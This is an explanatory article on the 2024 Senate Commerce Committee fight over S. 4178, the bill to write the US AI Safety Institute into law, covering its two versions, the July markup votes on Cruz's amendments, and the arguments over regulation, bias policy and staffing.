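# The 2024 Senate fight over writing the US AI Safety Institute into law

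## The institute and what the bill would have made law

The U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (AISI) was a unit of the US Commerce Department that tested AI models and wrote voluntary guidelines for the companies that build and use them. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 without an act of Congress. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators tried to write it into law through the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act (S. 4178). Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed the bill, as did a number of conservative groups, which saw it as a step towards federal regulation of AI. Much of the dispute concerned the powers the bill would have given the institute. The committee approved an amended text on 31 July 2024, but the bill expired at the end of that Congress without a floor vote.

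### A unit without a statute

The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the Commerce Department. NIST works on measurement and helps industry agree on technical standards, but it does not license products or fine companies. Its best-known AI work is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance on finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. NIST's statute provides for that framework but did not provide for a safety institute.

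President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, on 30 October 2023. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit* reported. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) presents the institute as the department's own creation, through NIST, to support the duties that the order had given the department. Press accounts often credit the order with creating the institute, as MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, did in 2024, but this is not quite right. The order's statement of purpose and principles, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), calls for standardized evaluations of AI systems and for "institutions" to understand their risks, but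 names no safety institute.

NIST soon invited outside organizations to join a consortium on AI safety and held a first workshop on 17 November (NIST, 2023). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later named Elizabeth Kelly director and Elham Tabassi chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. A year after the order, the U.S. Department of Commerce counted about 280 consortium members and listed new guidance and software among its results. According to MeriTalk, the institute's initial mission covered research on measuring AI safety, evaluations of models, and guidelines on matters such as detecting synthetic content.

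When an administration creates a unit by its own decision, the next one can close it, rename it or leave it without staff. This risk was plain by the summer of 2024, when the Republican platform promised to repeal the Biden order. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. In another order that month, he told White House officials to review every action that agencies had taken under the Biden order (Federal Register, 2025). The institute has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation since 2025.

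Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said her bill would codify the institute, meaning that an act of Congress would establish it and only Congress could abolish it. In the committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, she described the institute as "already developing voluntary guidelines and tests" for advanced models.

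### Two versions of one bill

Cantwell introduced S. 4178, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, on 18 April 2024 with Republicans Todd Young of Indiana and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Democrat John Hickenlooper of Colorado (U.S. Senate, 2024). Five more senators joined later: Republicans Roger Wicker and Mike Rounds, Democrats Ben Ray Luján and Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, and independent Kyrsten Sinema.

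The bill has two quite different versions. At the July committee meeting, the sponsors offered the Cantwell-Young Substitute, an amendment that replaced the whole April text. Cantwell reported the second version, also titled *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), to the full Senate on 18 December. It consists of the substitute and the committee's amendments to it, including section 304, on federal AI policies touching race and sex, and section 305, on temporary fellows in agencies.

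| Clause | Introduced text, April 2024 | Substitute, as reported in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal place | Free-standing section 101 | New section 22B of NIST's own statute |
| Deadline to set up the institute | One year | 90 days |
| Head | A director, reporting to the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs NIST | None specified |
| Mission | Three parts | One sentence |
| Functions | 20 | Seven |
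| Consortium of outside members | One report to Congress within two years | A report every year |
| Gifts to the institute | Allowed, except from foreign governments | No clause |
| Secrecy of company material | No clause beyond a general right not to disclose | Detailed protection |
| New enforcement power for NIST | None | None |
| Money for the institute | None authorized | None authorized |

The omission of a director looks like a redrafting error. Section 104 of the reported text still refers to "the Director of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute", but no other clause creates that office. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that works on risks from advanced AI, warned in its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) that the omission could slow decisions in the first year.

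### From twenty functions to seven

Under the April text, the institute would have helped companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems, given federal agencies technical help in adopting AI, and written guidelines to promote voluntary standards and innovation. The substitute kept only the help with best practices. It added that the practices may contribute to the work of standards development organizations, where companies and engineers agree on technical specifications.

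The seven remaining functions are lettered (A) to (G). Under (A), the institute would assess AI systems, using public or voluntarily provided information, and develop best practices for building and using them. Function (B) covers support for red-teaming (structured attempts to make a system fail) and joint test environments with allies. Functions (C) and (D) concern security. They cover both tools against attacks such as data poisoning, which corrupts a model's training data, and blue-teaming, an independent review of a system's defenses. The last three functions cover methods for detecting and labeling synthetic content (E), metrics for testing AI systems (F) and coordination with counterpart bodies abroad (G).

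The substitute's list omits much of what was in the April text, including measurement research by the institute into safety, explainability, interpretability and privacy; tools for agencies to track incidents of harm; the exchange of incident data with allies; and voluntary guidelines to keep AI systems from violating "privacy rights or other rights". It also omits the AI Risk Management Framework, which the April text had told the institute to extend to generative AI and adapt for particular sectors.

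The sponsors also changed the bill's wording. Guidelines for "safe development" became best practices for "reliable and secure development". The purpose of blue-teaming changed from addressing "risks and negative impacts" to addressing reliability, and the definition of red-teaming no longer mentioned harmful outputs. Except in the institute's name, the word "safety" does not appear in the substitute's mission or its seven functions. In its press summary, the committee promised "measurement science" and rigorous testing, which fits the April text more closely than the text it approved.

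Under the substitute, the institute could still have studied topics cut from the April list, such as interpretability and privacy, as long as the work served its mission. The April list opened with "are as follows", which normally marks a complete list, while the substitute's functions "include the following", which leaves room for others. But the institute would no longer have had to study those topics, and a later director of NIST could have dropped the work without breaking the law.

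### Testbeds with the national laboratories

Section 102, which is separate from the clauses on the institute, covers the gravest risks. It would have required NIST and the Department of Energy to set up a joint program of testbeds, or facilities for rigorous and repeatable testing, with help from the department's national laboratories. The program would have prioritized security vulnerabilities, using classified testbeds where necessary. The bill lists autonomous offensive cyber capabilities, weaknesses in AI software, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, critical infrastructure and energy security. Officials would also have had to consider how the tests apply to models trained mainly on biological sequence data that could help someone create a pandemic or a biological weapon.

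Most of that list was already in the April text, so the substitute narrowed the institute while keeping government work on dangerous capabilities. It did cut back the part of the program open to companies. Both versions would have let vendors of foundation models, which are large models adaptable to many tasks, volunteer them for testing, and the substitute extended the offer to vendors of AI agents and robots. But it dropped all seven activities the April text had specified, including benchmarks for bias, public evaluations and, where officials saw fit, public reports of the findings. It would also have ended the whole program seven years after enactment.

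The Future of Life Institute considered the testbeds one of the bill's most valuable parts because an impartial body would run tests that companies were unlikely to run themselves, or would run with a conflict of interest. It expected that making the vendor program voluntary would reduce participation.

### Standards alliances, regulatory barriers and money

Both versions of the bill would have directed the government to seek alliances on AI standards with like-minded countries. The April version listed the "coherent global application of artificial intelligence safety standards" as one aim of these alliances. The substitute instead called for standards development led by the private sector and for encouraging international bodies to adopt American technical standards. China could not have joined until the US Trade Representative found that it had met the commitments it made on entering the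 World Trade Organization. Even then, four senior officials would first have had to justify the cooperation to Congress on grounds of national security and human rights. The restriction covered only alliances between governments, and the same section left individuals and companies free to sit in standards bodies with Chinese members. The Future of Life Institute accepted the security concern but thought the clause could block technical exchanges on safety with China, where they might matter most.

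Section 121 would have required the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to report within a year on federal rules that impede AI innovation. This requirement is hard to square with the view that the bill was regulatory. The study also had to consider the effect of voluntary standards that the government had helped develop, which was close to what critics feared. The April version would also have required the study to cover the difficulties agencies face in enforcing the relevant laws, but the substitute dropped that requirement.

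Neither version authorizes any money for the institute. The only dollar figure tied to NIST in the reported text is the $500,000 to $1.25 million a year that its director could transfer to a new nonprofit, the Foundation for Standards and Metrology, from funds Congress had already authorized. The Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) did not estimate the bill's cost in annual appropriations. The testbeds would also have depended on NIST's budget, because section 104 requires reimbursement for the use of the national laboratories' computers and expertise unless officials waive it.

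Staffing is the only resource the bill clearly increases, and the increase is smaller than it may seem. Both versions raise the number of "critical technical experts" whom NIST may appoint under a special pay-setting authority from 15 to 30, and extend that authority to the end of 2035. This hiring power belongs to NIST as a whole, and the clause sets no limit on ordinary hiring. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless treated 30 as the size of the AI Safety Institute's staff and found it far too small. Writing the AI Safety Institute into law on these terms would have protected its existence and name, but an administration that disliked it could still have denied it resources.

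### Voluntary guidelines and the question of regulation

Both versions of the bill include a rule that nothing in the section on the institute gives the director of NIST new enforcement authority. The rule was already in the April version, so critics did not win it as a concession in July. The bill's other wording also suggests a role without enforcement, in which the institute would assist, support, share, coordinate and develop "voluntary" practices.

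S. 4178 was not a regulatory bill. The Congressional Budget Office, which must identify the mandates a bill would impose on private parties, found none in it. The office did find private-sector mandates in S. 3312, another AI bill that the committee approved on the same day as S. 4178. S. 3312 would have required companies with certain high-impact systems to certify compliance with federal testing standards, with civil penalties for violations.

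The substitute added two clauses, the first of which protects company data. Material that a company deems confidential would be exempt from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records, and only the company and the institute could have access to it. NIST could publish or share information only in "aggregated, deidentified" form. The second clause would exclude any entity under the ownership, control or influence of the government of a "covered nation", a term from defense law for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A foreign government's power over the entity's management would be enough, even if never used, as long as it could endanger classified information or contracts.

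Under these provisions, for example, NIST could have asked an American company to submit an unreleased model that writes software so that officials could find out whether it can also break into computer networks.

If the company agrees, it gives the government access to the model and whatever documents it chooses, and it decides which of these are confidential. Government staff then run their tests, perhaps in a classified facility at a national laboratory. Only the institute may see the confidential material if the company has dealt with the institute, but if the company came in through the testbed program, the parallel clause in section 102 lets all of NIST see it. Taken literally, that clause excludes the Department of Energy. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended this, since the department would run the program jointly with NIST. The clause also excludes the Departments of Defense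 and Homeland Security. The Future of Life Institute asked for an exception there, so that findings with consequences for national security could reach the agencies responsible for it.

The confidentiality clauses cover what the company provides, and no clause expressly covers what the testers find. Officials could release findings pooled across several models, but it is unclear whether they could publish a result that names the model. The Future of Life Institute wanted the word "deidentified" to apply only to data about users, so that it would not be used to hide model names and version numbers. Even if testing showed that the model could break into networks, no provision would let NIST delay its release, order a repair or impose a fine.

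If the company refuses, the bill imposes no consequence. It gives NIST no subpoena power and creates no licensing requirement, and under section 102 nobody has to disclose trade secrets or other confidential business information. The institute could still examine anything public, including the finished product once it is on sale.

Pressure on that company could come from elsewhere. A federal purchasing office might ask bidders whether their models had gone through NIST's tests, or a regulator with its own powers might copy a voluntary guideline into a binding rule. The bill neither requires nor prevents this, since its no-enforcement clause restrains only the director of NIST. A rival House bill would have barred federal and state governments from regulating a company with the information it had given to NIST. S. 4178 has no such clause, although its secrecy rules would have kept most of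 the raw material from regulators. Cruz's claim that voluntary guidance turns into regulation depends on how agencies would behave, which the bill's wording cannot settle. The committee did not explain what it expected. According to *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), from the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, Cantwell reported the bill "without written report", so it lacked the document in which a committee usually explains the purpose of a bill's clauses.

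## The July 2024 committee markup: amendments and votes

The Senate Commerce Committee voted on S. 4178 on 31 July 2024 at a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and decides whether to send it to the full chamber. The vote came about three months late. The committee had planned a markup of AI bills for 1 May but postponed it because of a Federal Aviation Administration bill, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce scheduling delays tech action* (2024). DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* reports that the committee pulled S. 4178 from the agenda for a May markup. This was probably the markup planned for 1 May. Axios' *Senate Commerce to take up AI bills next week* (2024) then gave 22 May as the day of the vote, but the committee never confirmed that date.

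In June the obstacle was Cantwell's radio spectrum bill, which Cruz opposed with a competing bill. Todd Young, the lead Republican sponsor of S. 4178, told Axios that the spectrum negotiations had held up his AI bills. An unnamed Senate aide accused Republicans of "throwing sand in the gears" because they disliked a deal on spectrum. Cruz blamed Majority Leader Schumer and pointed out that the chair controls the markup. Schumer's spokeswoman replied that he wanted the AI bills out of committee as quickly as possible. None of them attributed the spring delays to a dispute over the AI Safety Institute. According to Axios' *Senate Commerce tries to boost AI and privacy before August recess* (2024), by 11 July Cantwell was aiming for a markup at the end of the month, only days before senators went home for August.

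The institute became a point of conflict once the markup date was firm. Cruz filed dozens of amendments to the bills on the agenda, enough to take up hours of the meeting, according to an industry source in Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). One amendment, which had no co-sponsors, would have replaced the whole of S. 4178 with a different bill. It would have imposed a 10-year moratorium on AI regulations in the Biden AI executive order, the AI Bill of Rights (a set of non-binding principles from the Biden White House) or similar documents. It would also have required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department, and the White House to keep federal agencies away from the idea that the United States is "fundamentally racist or sexist".

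Cruz never called up this amendment, which is the step that puts a filed amendment before the committee for a vote. But its words about a fundamentally racist or sexist country reappear in section 304 of the reported bill, and at the meeting Cruz proposed a narrower version of its requirement for congressional approval.

### The package

The agenda ran to 33 bills, eight of them on AI. After the opening statements, in which Cruz attacked the AI bills as a step towards European-style regulation, Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, moved that the committee approve S. 4178 with the Cantwell-Young Substitute and nine changes to it. A machine-made transcript from Forbes preserves the list:

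- Budd 1, Budd 2 (as modified) and Budd 3, from Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican
- Cruz 4 and Cruz 5
- Schatz 3, Schatz 4 (as modified) and Schatz 6, from Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat
- Young 1

No senator described or debated any of the nine amendments. The chair and the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) had been negotiating changes to the bills before the meeting, and the package was presumably the result. The reported bill includes all nine without marking which words came from which amendment, so the contributions of Budd, Schatz and Young are hard to identify. Cruz's are easier to identify, and the evidence for them is given below.

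### Three roll calls

Cruz then called up three more amendments and lost all three votes. The committee had 14 members on the Democratic side, including the independent Kyrsten Sinema, and 13 Republicans. J.D. Vance, a Republican, missed the first vote and had not left a proxy, which would have let a colleague vote for him.

Cruz 1 would have barred the government from requiring environmental impact assessments or climate analyses for AI development. Cruz argued that NIST's new guidance on generative AI listed environmental impacts among the risks, that the bill would let the institute make this guidance the standard for regulating AI, and that agencies would then demand an assessment for every innovation. The text before the committee did not support the second claim, because the substitute's list of functions no longer mentioned NIST's risk framework and the bill gave NIST no new enforcement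 authority. Cantwell did not make that point. She defended technical standards in general, which she said affect about 93% of global trade, and asked for a no vote. The amendment failed 12 to 14, on party lines.

Some Democrats did want NIST to take up the subject. Twenty minutes later, Ed Markey of Massachusetts proposed an amendment to another AI bill that would have had NIST convene a consortium to measure AI's energy use and environmental effects and run a voluntary reporting program. He said the risk of climate change belonged with NIST's work on AI risk. John Hickenlooper, a Democrat and a sponsor of S. 4178, declined to support him, and Markey withdrew the amendment because he lacked the votes. The committee was far from requiring the assessments Cruz predicted, since even voluntary reporting lacked majority support.

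Cruz 3 would have repealed the Biden executive order. Cruz contrasted the order with the Clinton administration's light touch towards the early internet, and predicted that a new President Trump would rescind it on his first day, which he did. Cantwell answered that nothing else before the committee mentioned the order, and that she wanted the administration to move faster on AI threats, including companies that use personal data to raise prices. This amendment also failed 12 to 14. The transcript is garbled where Budd and Marsha Blackburn answer, and it shows no answer from Vance. Since a total of 12 leaves room for only one missing Republican, Budd and Blackburn probably both voted for the amendment.

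All three Republican sponsors on the committee, Young, Blackburn and Roger Wicker, therefore voted for both amendments. Their votes for Cruz 3 were consistent with sponsoring the bill, because the amended bill would have abolished the order and still written the institute into law. These senators could support a testing body at NIST without supporting the policy under which the Biden administration had created it.

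Cruz 10 concerned agreements with foreign governments on "the oversight and regulation" of private-sector AI. Cruz introduced it as a duty to notify Congress, but the text he then read aloud was much stronger. No such agreement, contract or memorandum would have taken effect until both chambers passed a joint resolution approving it, so Congress could have blocked one by not acting.

Cantwell objected that the agreements were non-binding, citing a memorandum with Japan on testing composite materials for aircraft. As she described it, the memorandum had nothing to do with regulating AI, so the amendment probably would not have covered it. It was less clear whether the amendment covered the Commerce Department's 2024 agreement with the UK's AI Safety Institute, which Cruz himself had raised and whose details he said were almost entirely secret. Joint testing of models is not obviously "oversight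 and regulation", but a cautious agency lawyer might have sent such an agreement to Congress anyway. The bill made coordination with foreign institutes one of the US institute's functions, so the amendment could have slowed part of its ordinary work.

Cruz predicted another party-line vote, but Young voted no. The clerk announced 15 noes and 11 yeses. The transcript prints an "Aye" after Vance's name, which would make 12 yeses, but this is probably a transcription error. The amendment would have failed either way.

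### The voice vote and the count of Cruz's amendments

Klobuchar then asked for a vote on her motion. Cantwell called for the ayes and noes and declared the motion carried, less than 19 minutes after Klobuchar had made it. The Senate Commerce Committee's (2024) list of actions records that S. 4178 passed by voice vote.

The committee approved S. 4178 and a package of nine amendments together by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted on either. Cruz had spent much of the morning attacking the bill, but nobody asked for a roll call, and nothing in the record shows that he voted against it. Minutes later, the committee did hold a roll call on the CREATE AI Act, which would have given researchers shared computing power and data. That bill passed 19 to 7, with Cruz opposed.

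| Cruz amendment to S. 4178 | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 10-year moratorium on federal AI rules drawn from the executive order or the AI Bill of Rights | Filed, never called up |
| Cruz 1 | No compulsory environmental assessments | Failed 12–14 |
| Cruz 3 | Repeal of the executive order | Failed 12–14 |
| Cruz 10 | Congressional approval of international agreements on AI regulation | Failed 11–15 |
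| Cruz 4 and Cruz 5 | Very probably sections 304 and 305 | Accepted in the package |

The committee accepted two amendments to this bill and rejected three, but press reports gave different counts. Axios' *Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills* (2024) mentioned only amendments that failed. MeriTalk reported that "at least one" had been approved, and Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances* reported "several". Some of the confusion may come from the numbering, which restarts with each bill. On the same morning, the committee accepted amendments also called Cruz 1 and Cruz 3 to a bill on outside evaluation of AI systems.

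### Section 305: outside staff in federal agencies

Section 305 of the reported bill covers "temporary fellows", which include fellows, contractors, consultants and anyone else who works for an agency without being a federal employee. Before a temporary fellow worked on AI or another critical technology under the act, the fellow and the agency's head would both have had to sign a certificate. The certificate would have stated that the fellow would perform no inherently governmental function, meaning work that the law reserves for officials, such as setting policy or committing public money. The agency would have had 30 days to send a copy to the White House budget office and the leaders of four congressional committees.

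Each agency's inspector general would also have audited the agency's use of fellows every year. The audit would have covered how many fellows the agency used, who paid them, what work they did, what authority the agency had used to take them on, and whether everyone had followed the rule on certificates. Congress would have received the findings.

The attribution of this section to Cruz is inferred from its subject. In his opening statement he accused AI companies of placing former employees in government to write rules in their favor, and a senior Republican aide had made a similar complaint to Axios the day before. The section is an odd remedy for that complaint, because it would not have covered people who leave a technology company to become regular federal employees. It would have covered people whom a company or foundation still pays while they work in an agency, but it would have exposed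 the arrangement without banning it.

The definition is also very broad. Contractors run most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the bill relied on those laboratories for its testbeds. Taken literally, section 305 would have required the Secretary of Energy to sign a certificate for each laboratory scientist who worked on the testbeds.

### Section 304: what agencies could no longer recommend

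The evidence that Cruz wrote section 304 is much stronger, because a commentary from the time quotes his amendment at length and the wording matches the reported bill. The section would have required the President to issue a directive through the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy within seven days of enactment. The directive would have barred federal agencies from adopting any policy on AI or other automated systems that would "require, recommend, promote, or encourage" any of 13 listed ideas.

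The first nine items concern race and sex and have little to do with technology. They would have barred agencies from promoting the idea that one race or sex is superior to another, that people are inherently racist or sexist because of their race or sex, that people should feel guilty because of their race or sex, or that a belief in hard work is racist. Few agencies could have had such statements in their AI policies, so these items would have changed little in practice.

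The remaining four would have had real effects. They would have stopped agencies from requiring or encouraging the following:

- (10) designing AI systems "in an equitable way that prevents disparate impacts", which arise when a neutral rule or system has unequal effects on protected groups
- (11) modifying input data to prevent such impacts
- (12) assessing a system for disparate impact or equity before putting it to use
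- (13) having federal agencies review input data to ensure that a system meets the agency's view of bias or misinformation and contains no positions contrary to the government's

Items 10 and 11 cover any "protected class or other societal classification", not only race and sex, and the bill does not define "other societal classification". Section 305 applies only to work under the act, but section 304 would have governed the AI policies of every federal agency, with no exception for civil rights law. In some fields, including employment, a practice with a disparate impact can be illegal even when nobody intended to discriminate. Section 304 does not specify what an agency should do when it enforces such a law against a company that uses AI.

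Companies would still have been free to test their software for unequal results and retrain it. A bank could have done this with its lending software, but a financial regulator could not have advised it to. An agency also could not have adopted such a policy for the AI systems it deployed itself. If a program for spotting benefit fraud flagged one ethnic group far more often than others, officials could have corrected the data because the results were inaccurate, but they could not have had a policy of correcting data to prevent the disparity.

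The word "encourage" matters for NIST because the agency issues almost only voluntary guidance, so a ban limited to binding rules would hardly have affected it. The generative AI guidance that Cruz criticized at the markup listed the worsening of "historical, societal and systemic biases" as a risk. NIST could probably have continued to describe and measure that risk, but it could not have recommended an equity assessment as the remedy.

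### Reactions to the equity amendment

The three roll calls show that the Democratic majority had the votes to defeat section 304, but it accepted the section anyway. A committee spokesperson told the news site FedScoop, in remarks that IT Brew (2024) reprinted, that Cantwell, the chair, had not wanted to give Cruz "a platform to amplify divisive rhetoric and delay committee progress" and expected "many opportunities to fix the legislation" later. The spokesperson added that Cantwell had the support of the other Republican senators.

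This account is believable, given the dozens of amendments Cruz had filed and the number of bills still waiting. The outcome looks like a deal in which Cruz held back most of his amendments, although the spokesperson described only a choice by the chair. The downside was that the committee approved a government-wide change in anti-discrimination policy without debate. The committee's press release that day quoted five of the bill's sponsors, none of whom mentioned the change.

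Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had contributed to the AI Bill of Rights, wrote that the amendment would destroy Cantwell's bill and gut the executive order, the budget office's guidance to agencies and "any future action" by the federal government on AI. He was right about much of the equity policy in those documents, because section 304 would have prohibited agencies from even recommending it. But he overstated the rest. The substitute gave the institute no equity tasks, so its work on security, synthetic content and testing methods could have continued, as could federal policy on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

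Dean Ball, who shared Cruz's dislike of AI regulation, also thought Venkatasubramanian was "probably overstating" the point. In Hyperdimensional's *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Ball compared the first nine items to a series of tweets but supported the aim of the last four. He took them to be aimed at algorithmic impact assessments, reviews in which an organization identifies an automated system's risks, including discrimination, and plans how to reduce them. Ball accepted that language models show racial bias, but objected that laws requiring such assessments presume an algorithm guilty, rarely compare it with the human decisions it replaces, and put the work on small businesses that only use the software. He argued that almost every way of making decisions would be discriminatory if any difference between groups counted as discrimination.

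That is a serious argument against mandatory assessments for private companies, but it does not justify all of section 304, which would also have prohibited voluntary advice and limited what agencies could do about their own systems. A narrower amendment could have banned the mandates and still allowed voluntary advice.

The section would have regulated only federal agencies, so a company could still have trained a model to express any view it liked. Some coverage misread it as regulating what chatbots say. IT Brew, for example, described it as barring generative AI from promoting certain ideas about race.

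The Democrats' chance to fix the bill never came, and both sections were still in it when it expired.

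## The case against the institute and the case for it

Cruz argued against the AI Safety Institute in a staffing inquiry opened on 1 July 2024, in his statements at the markup on 31 July, and in a letter to the Attorney General that November. He said that the institute would bring left-wing politics into AI, that its voluntary guidance would become regulation, that large technology companies would benefit from it, and that it addressed imaginary dangers while China caught up. Supporters replied mostly through Cantwell and joint letters to Congress.

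### Bias, misinformation and censorship

Cruz saw three of the risks in NIST's generative AI guidance (misinformation, environmental impacts and bias) as signs of a political program. In the November letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he wrote that the Biden AI executive order set out a plan for the government to "determine what content Americans can see and share". He also compared NIST's concern with misinformation to the reasons he said the federal cybersecurity agency had given for censoring Americans in 2020.

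NIST's guidance covers all three subjects, but it lists twelve risks, and Cruz left out several that few conservatives would dispute, such as cyberattacks, leaks of personal data, and help with chemical and biological weapons. The guidance is also only advice to organizations that build and use AI models, and gives no official the power to remove or block anything.

The claim that such advice leads to censorship is an inference. A company that wants to please the government might train its model to avoid certain subjects, and its users would never learn why. That worry is reasonable, but Cruz's examples of censorship involved the cybersecurity agency and the European Union's action against the social network X under a binding law, not the institute.

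This complaint applied poorly to the bill, given the cuts in the substitute and the ban in section 304. Supporters barely responded to it. Neither of their two largest joint letters mentions bias or misinformation, and Cantwell defended the bill on grounds of reliability and competitiveness.

At the markup Cruz spoke of "a radical AI Safety Institute", as MeriTalk reported, and in November he wrote of "the radical left". The word "woke" appears in neither his opening statement nor the November letter. His Senate Commerce Committee did use it in 2025, in *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, but about a privacy organization, the Future of Privacy Forum. That year the Trump administration told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework, according to Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*. Cruz had read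 out a very similar list.

Conservative organizations outside Congress shared some of his concerns. *Initiative #7* (2025), by the Media Research Center's MRC Free Speech America, counts the Biden order among 57 "censorship initiatives" and lists NIST as one of the agencies involved. The group also noted that the Trump administration had renamed the institute "instead of dismantling" it.

A week after the presidential election, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, published *America is Sleepwalking Into a Permanent DEI Bureaucracy That Regulates AI* (2024). The title resembles Cruz's own criticism (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion), but the paper describes the Biden order as introducing "almost no regulations" apart from a "modest reporting requirement" for companies training the very largest models. This is hard to reconcile with Cruz's claim that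 the order let the government decide what Americans could see.

### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

Cantwell told the committee that S. 4178 did "not include any new requirement on companies". That was accurate, and Cruz came close to conceding it later that morning when, according to the Forbes transcript, he described S. 3312, the bill with compulsory certification, as the only AI bill on the agenda that contemplated mandatory standards. He objected to S. 4178 because he said agencies would later adopt NIST's guidance, and companies would then be audited against a document Congress had never voted on.

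Cruz himself gave an example of how this can happen with a different product. The committee was also considering a bill on lithium-ion batteries, which had caused fatal fires in electric bikes and scooters. Cruz proposed requiring the Consumer Product Safety Commission to adopt the existing voluntary standards for these batteries, which New York City had already adopted. He preferred this to letting the commission write its own rule because it left the commission less discretion.

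The committee rejected his amendment, but the example supports his general point, because one city had made a voluntary standard binding and a senator wanted to make it binding nationwide. It also shows that this can happen without bypassing elected officials, since the city council made the first decision and Congress would have made the second.

NIST's voluntary AI guidance has similarly acquired legal weight. In May 2024, two months before the markup, Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed a law against discrimination by AI systems. In its original form, the law required businesses that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to run a risk management program. It named NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as one of the standards for judging that program, and a company that followed the framework could cite that in its legal defense. In 2025, the legislature postponed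 the law's start, so no business had to comply for at least two years after the signing.

Some critics on the right came to see the states as the main problem. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem* that state measures like Colorado's were a more serious threat because they "would directly regulate private AI development and use".

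NIST's statute already provided for the framework Colorado used, so defeating S. 4178 could not have kept it out of state law. Cruz's argument applies better to the institute's future work, because a permanent body that kept producing best practices and test methods would have given legislatures and purchasing offices more to adopt. Each adoption would still have required its own political decision, though Cruz treated adoption as nearly automatic.

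### Who stood to gain

Cruz's opening statement, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, describes a process of regulatory capture in which wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the power and danger of their products, then ask the government to save them from themselves. He says their companies place former employees in agencies and in Congress to write the rules, and applaud the new bureaucracy. The rules then protect large companies from competition and enrich what he calls "the consultant and contractor class".

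Cruz's evidence for the staffing claim came mainly from his July inquiry. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin. Officials* reports that he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Commerce and Transportation to ask about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act program, which lets universities, nonprofits and some other organizations lend staff to agencies while still paying them. The Biden order had given agencies more than 100 tasks. By April the White House had reported that agencies had completed every required action, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI roles, so Cruz suspected that borrowed staff had done much of the work.

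He cited a 2022 press report that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had used the program to fund the placement of associates in the White House science office. He also cited a March 2024 report that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz was paying the salaries of AI fellows at the National Security Council and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. Agencies did not have to report such assignments to the government's personnel office.

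The lack of disclosure was a real weakness, and section 305 of the reported bill would have partly addressed it. Cruz's two examples prove less than he claimed. Both men had invested in AI companies, so a conflict of interest is plausible, but both had left the large technology companies that made them rich. The committee's announcement cites no fellow who changed a rule in a company's favor, and it does not mention the AI Safety Institute.

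At the markup, Cruz described the institute as "run by White House political officials and members of big tech". This had some basis, since the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had come from the White House and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had once worked at OpenAI. But its chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, was a longtime NIST scientist, and the institute answered to NIST's leadership. Its consortium was open to universities and advocacy groups as well as companies.

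### The letters in support

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, gave the bill its first endorsement a week after it was introduced. Its *Letter in Support of the “The Future of AI Innovation Act* (2024) backed the April text, including the testbeds and the plans for international cooperation on standards.

On 29 July, two days before the markup, a much larger group sent a letter with 49 signatories, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. The signatories included Amazon, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as small AI companies such as Clarifai and Leela AI, the open-source research group EleutherAI, several universities and organizations concerned with catastrophic risk. Cantwell entered the letter into the record and remarked that it was hard to get Public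 Knowledge, a digital rights group, and the defense contractor Palantir to sign the same letter.

The signatories asked Congress to give the institute a statutory basis, but their letter did not mention S. 4178. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* nevertheless presented them as "urging passage" of the bill, and Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the bill. The letter supports only the conclusion that in July those three companies wanted Congress to authorize the institute. It did not commit them to any particular text.

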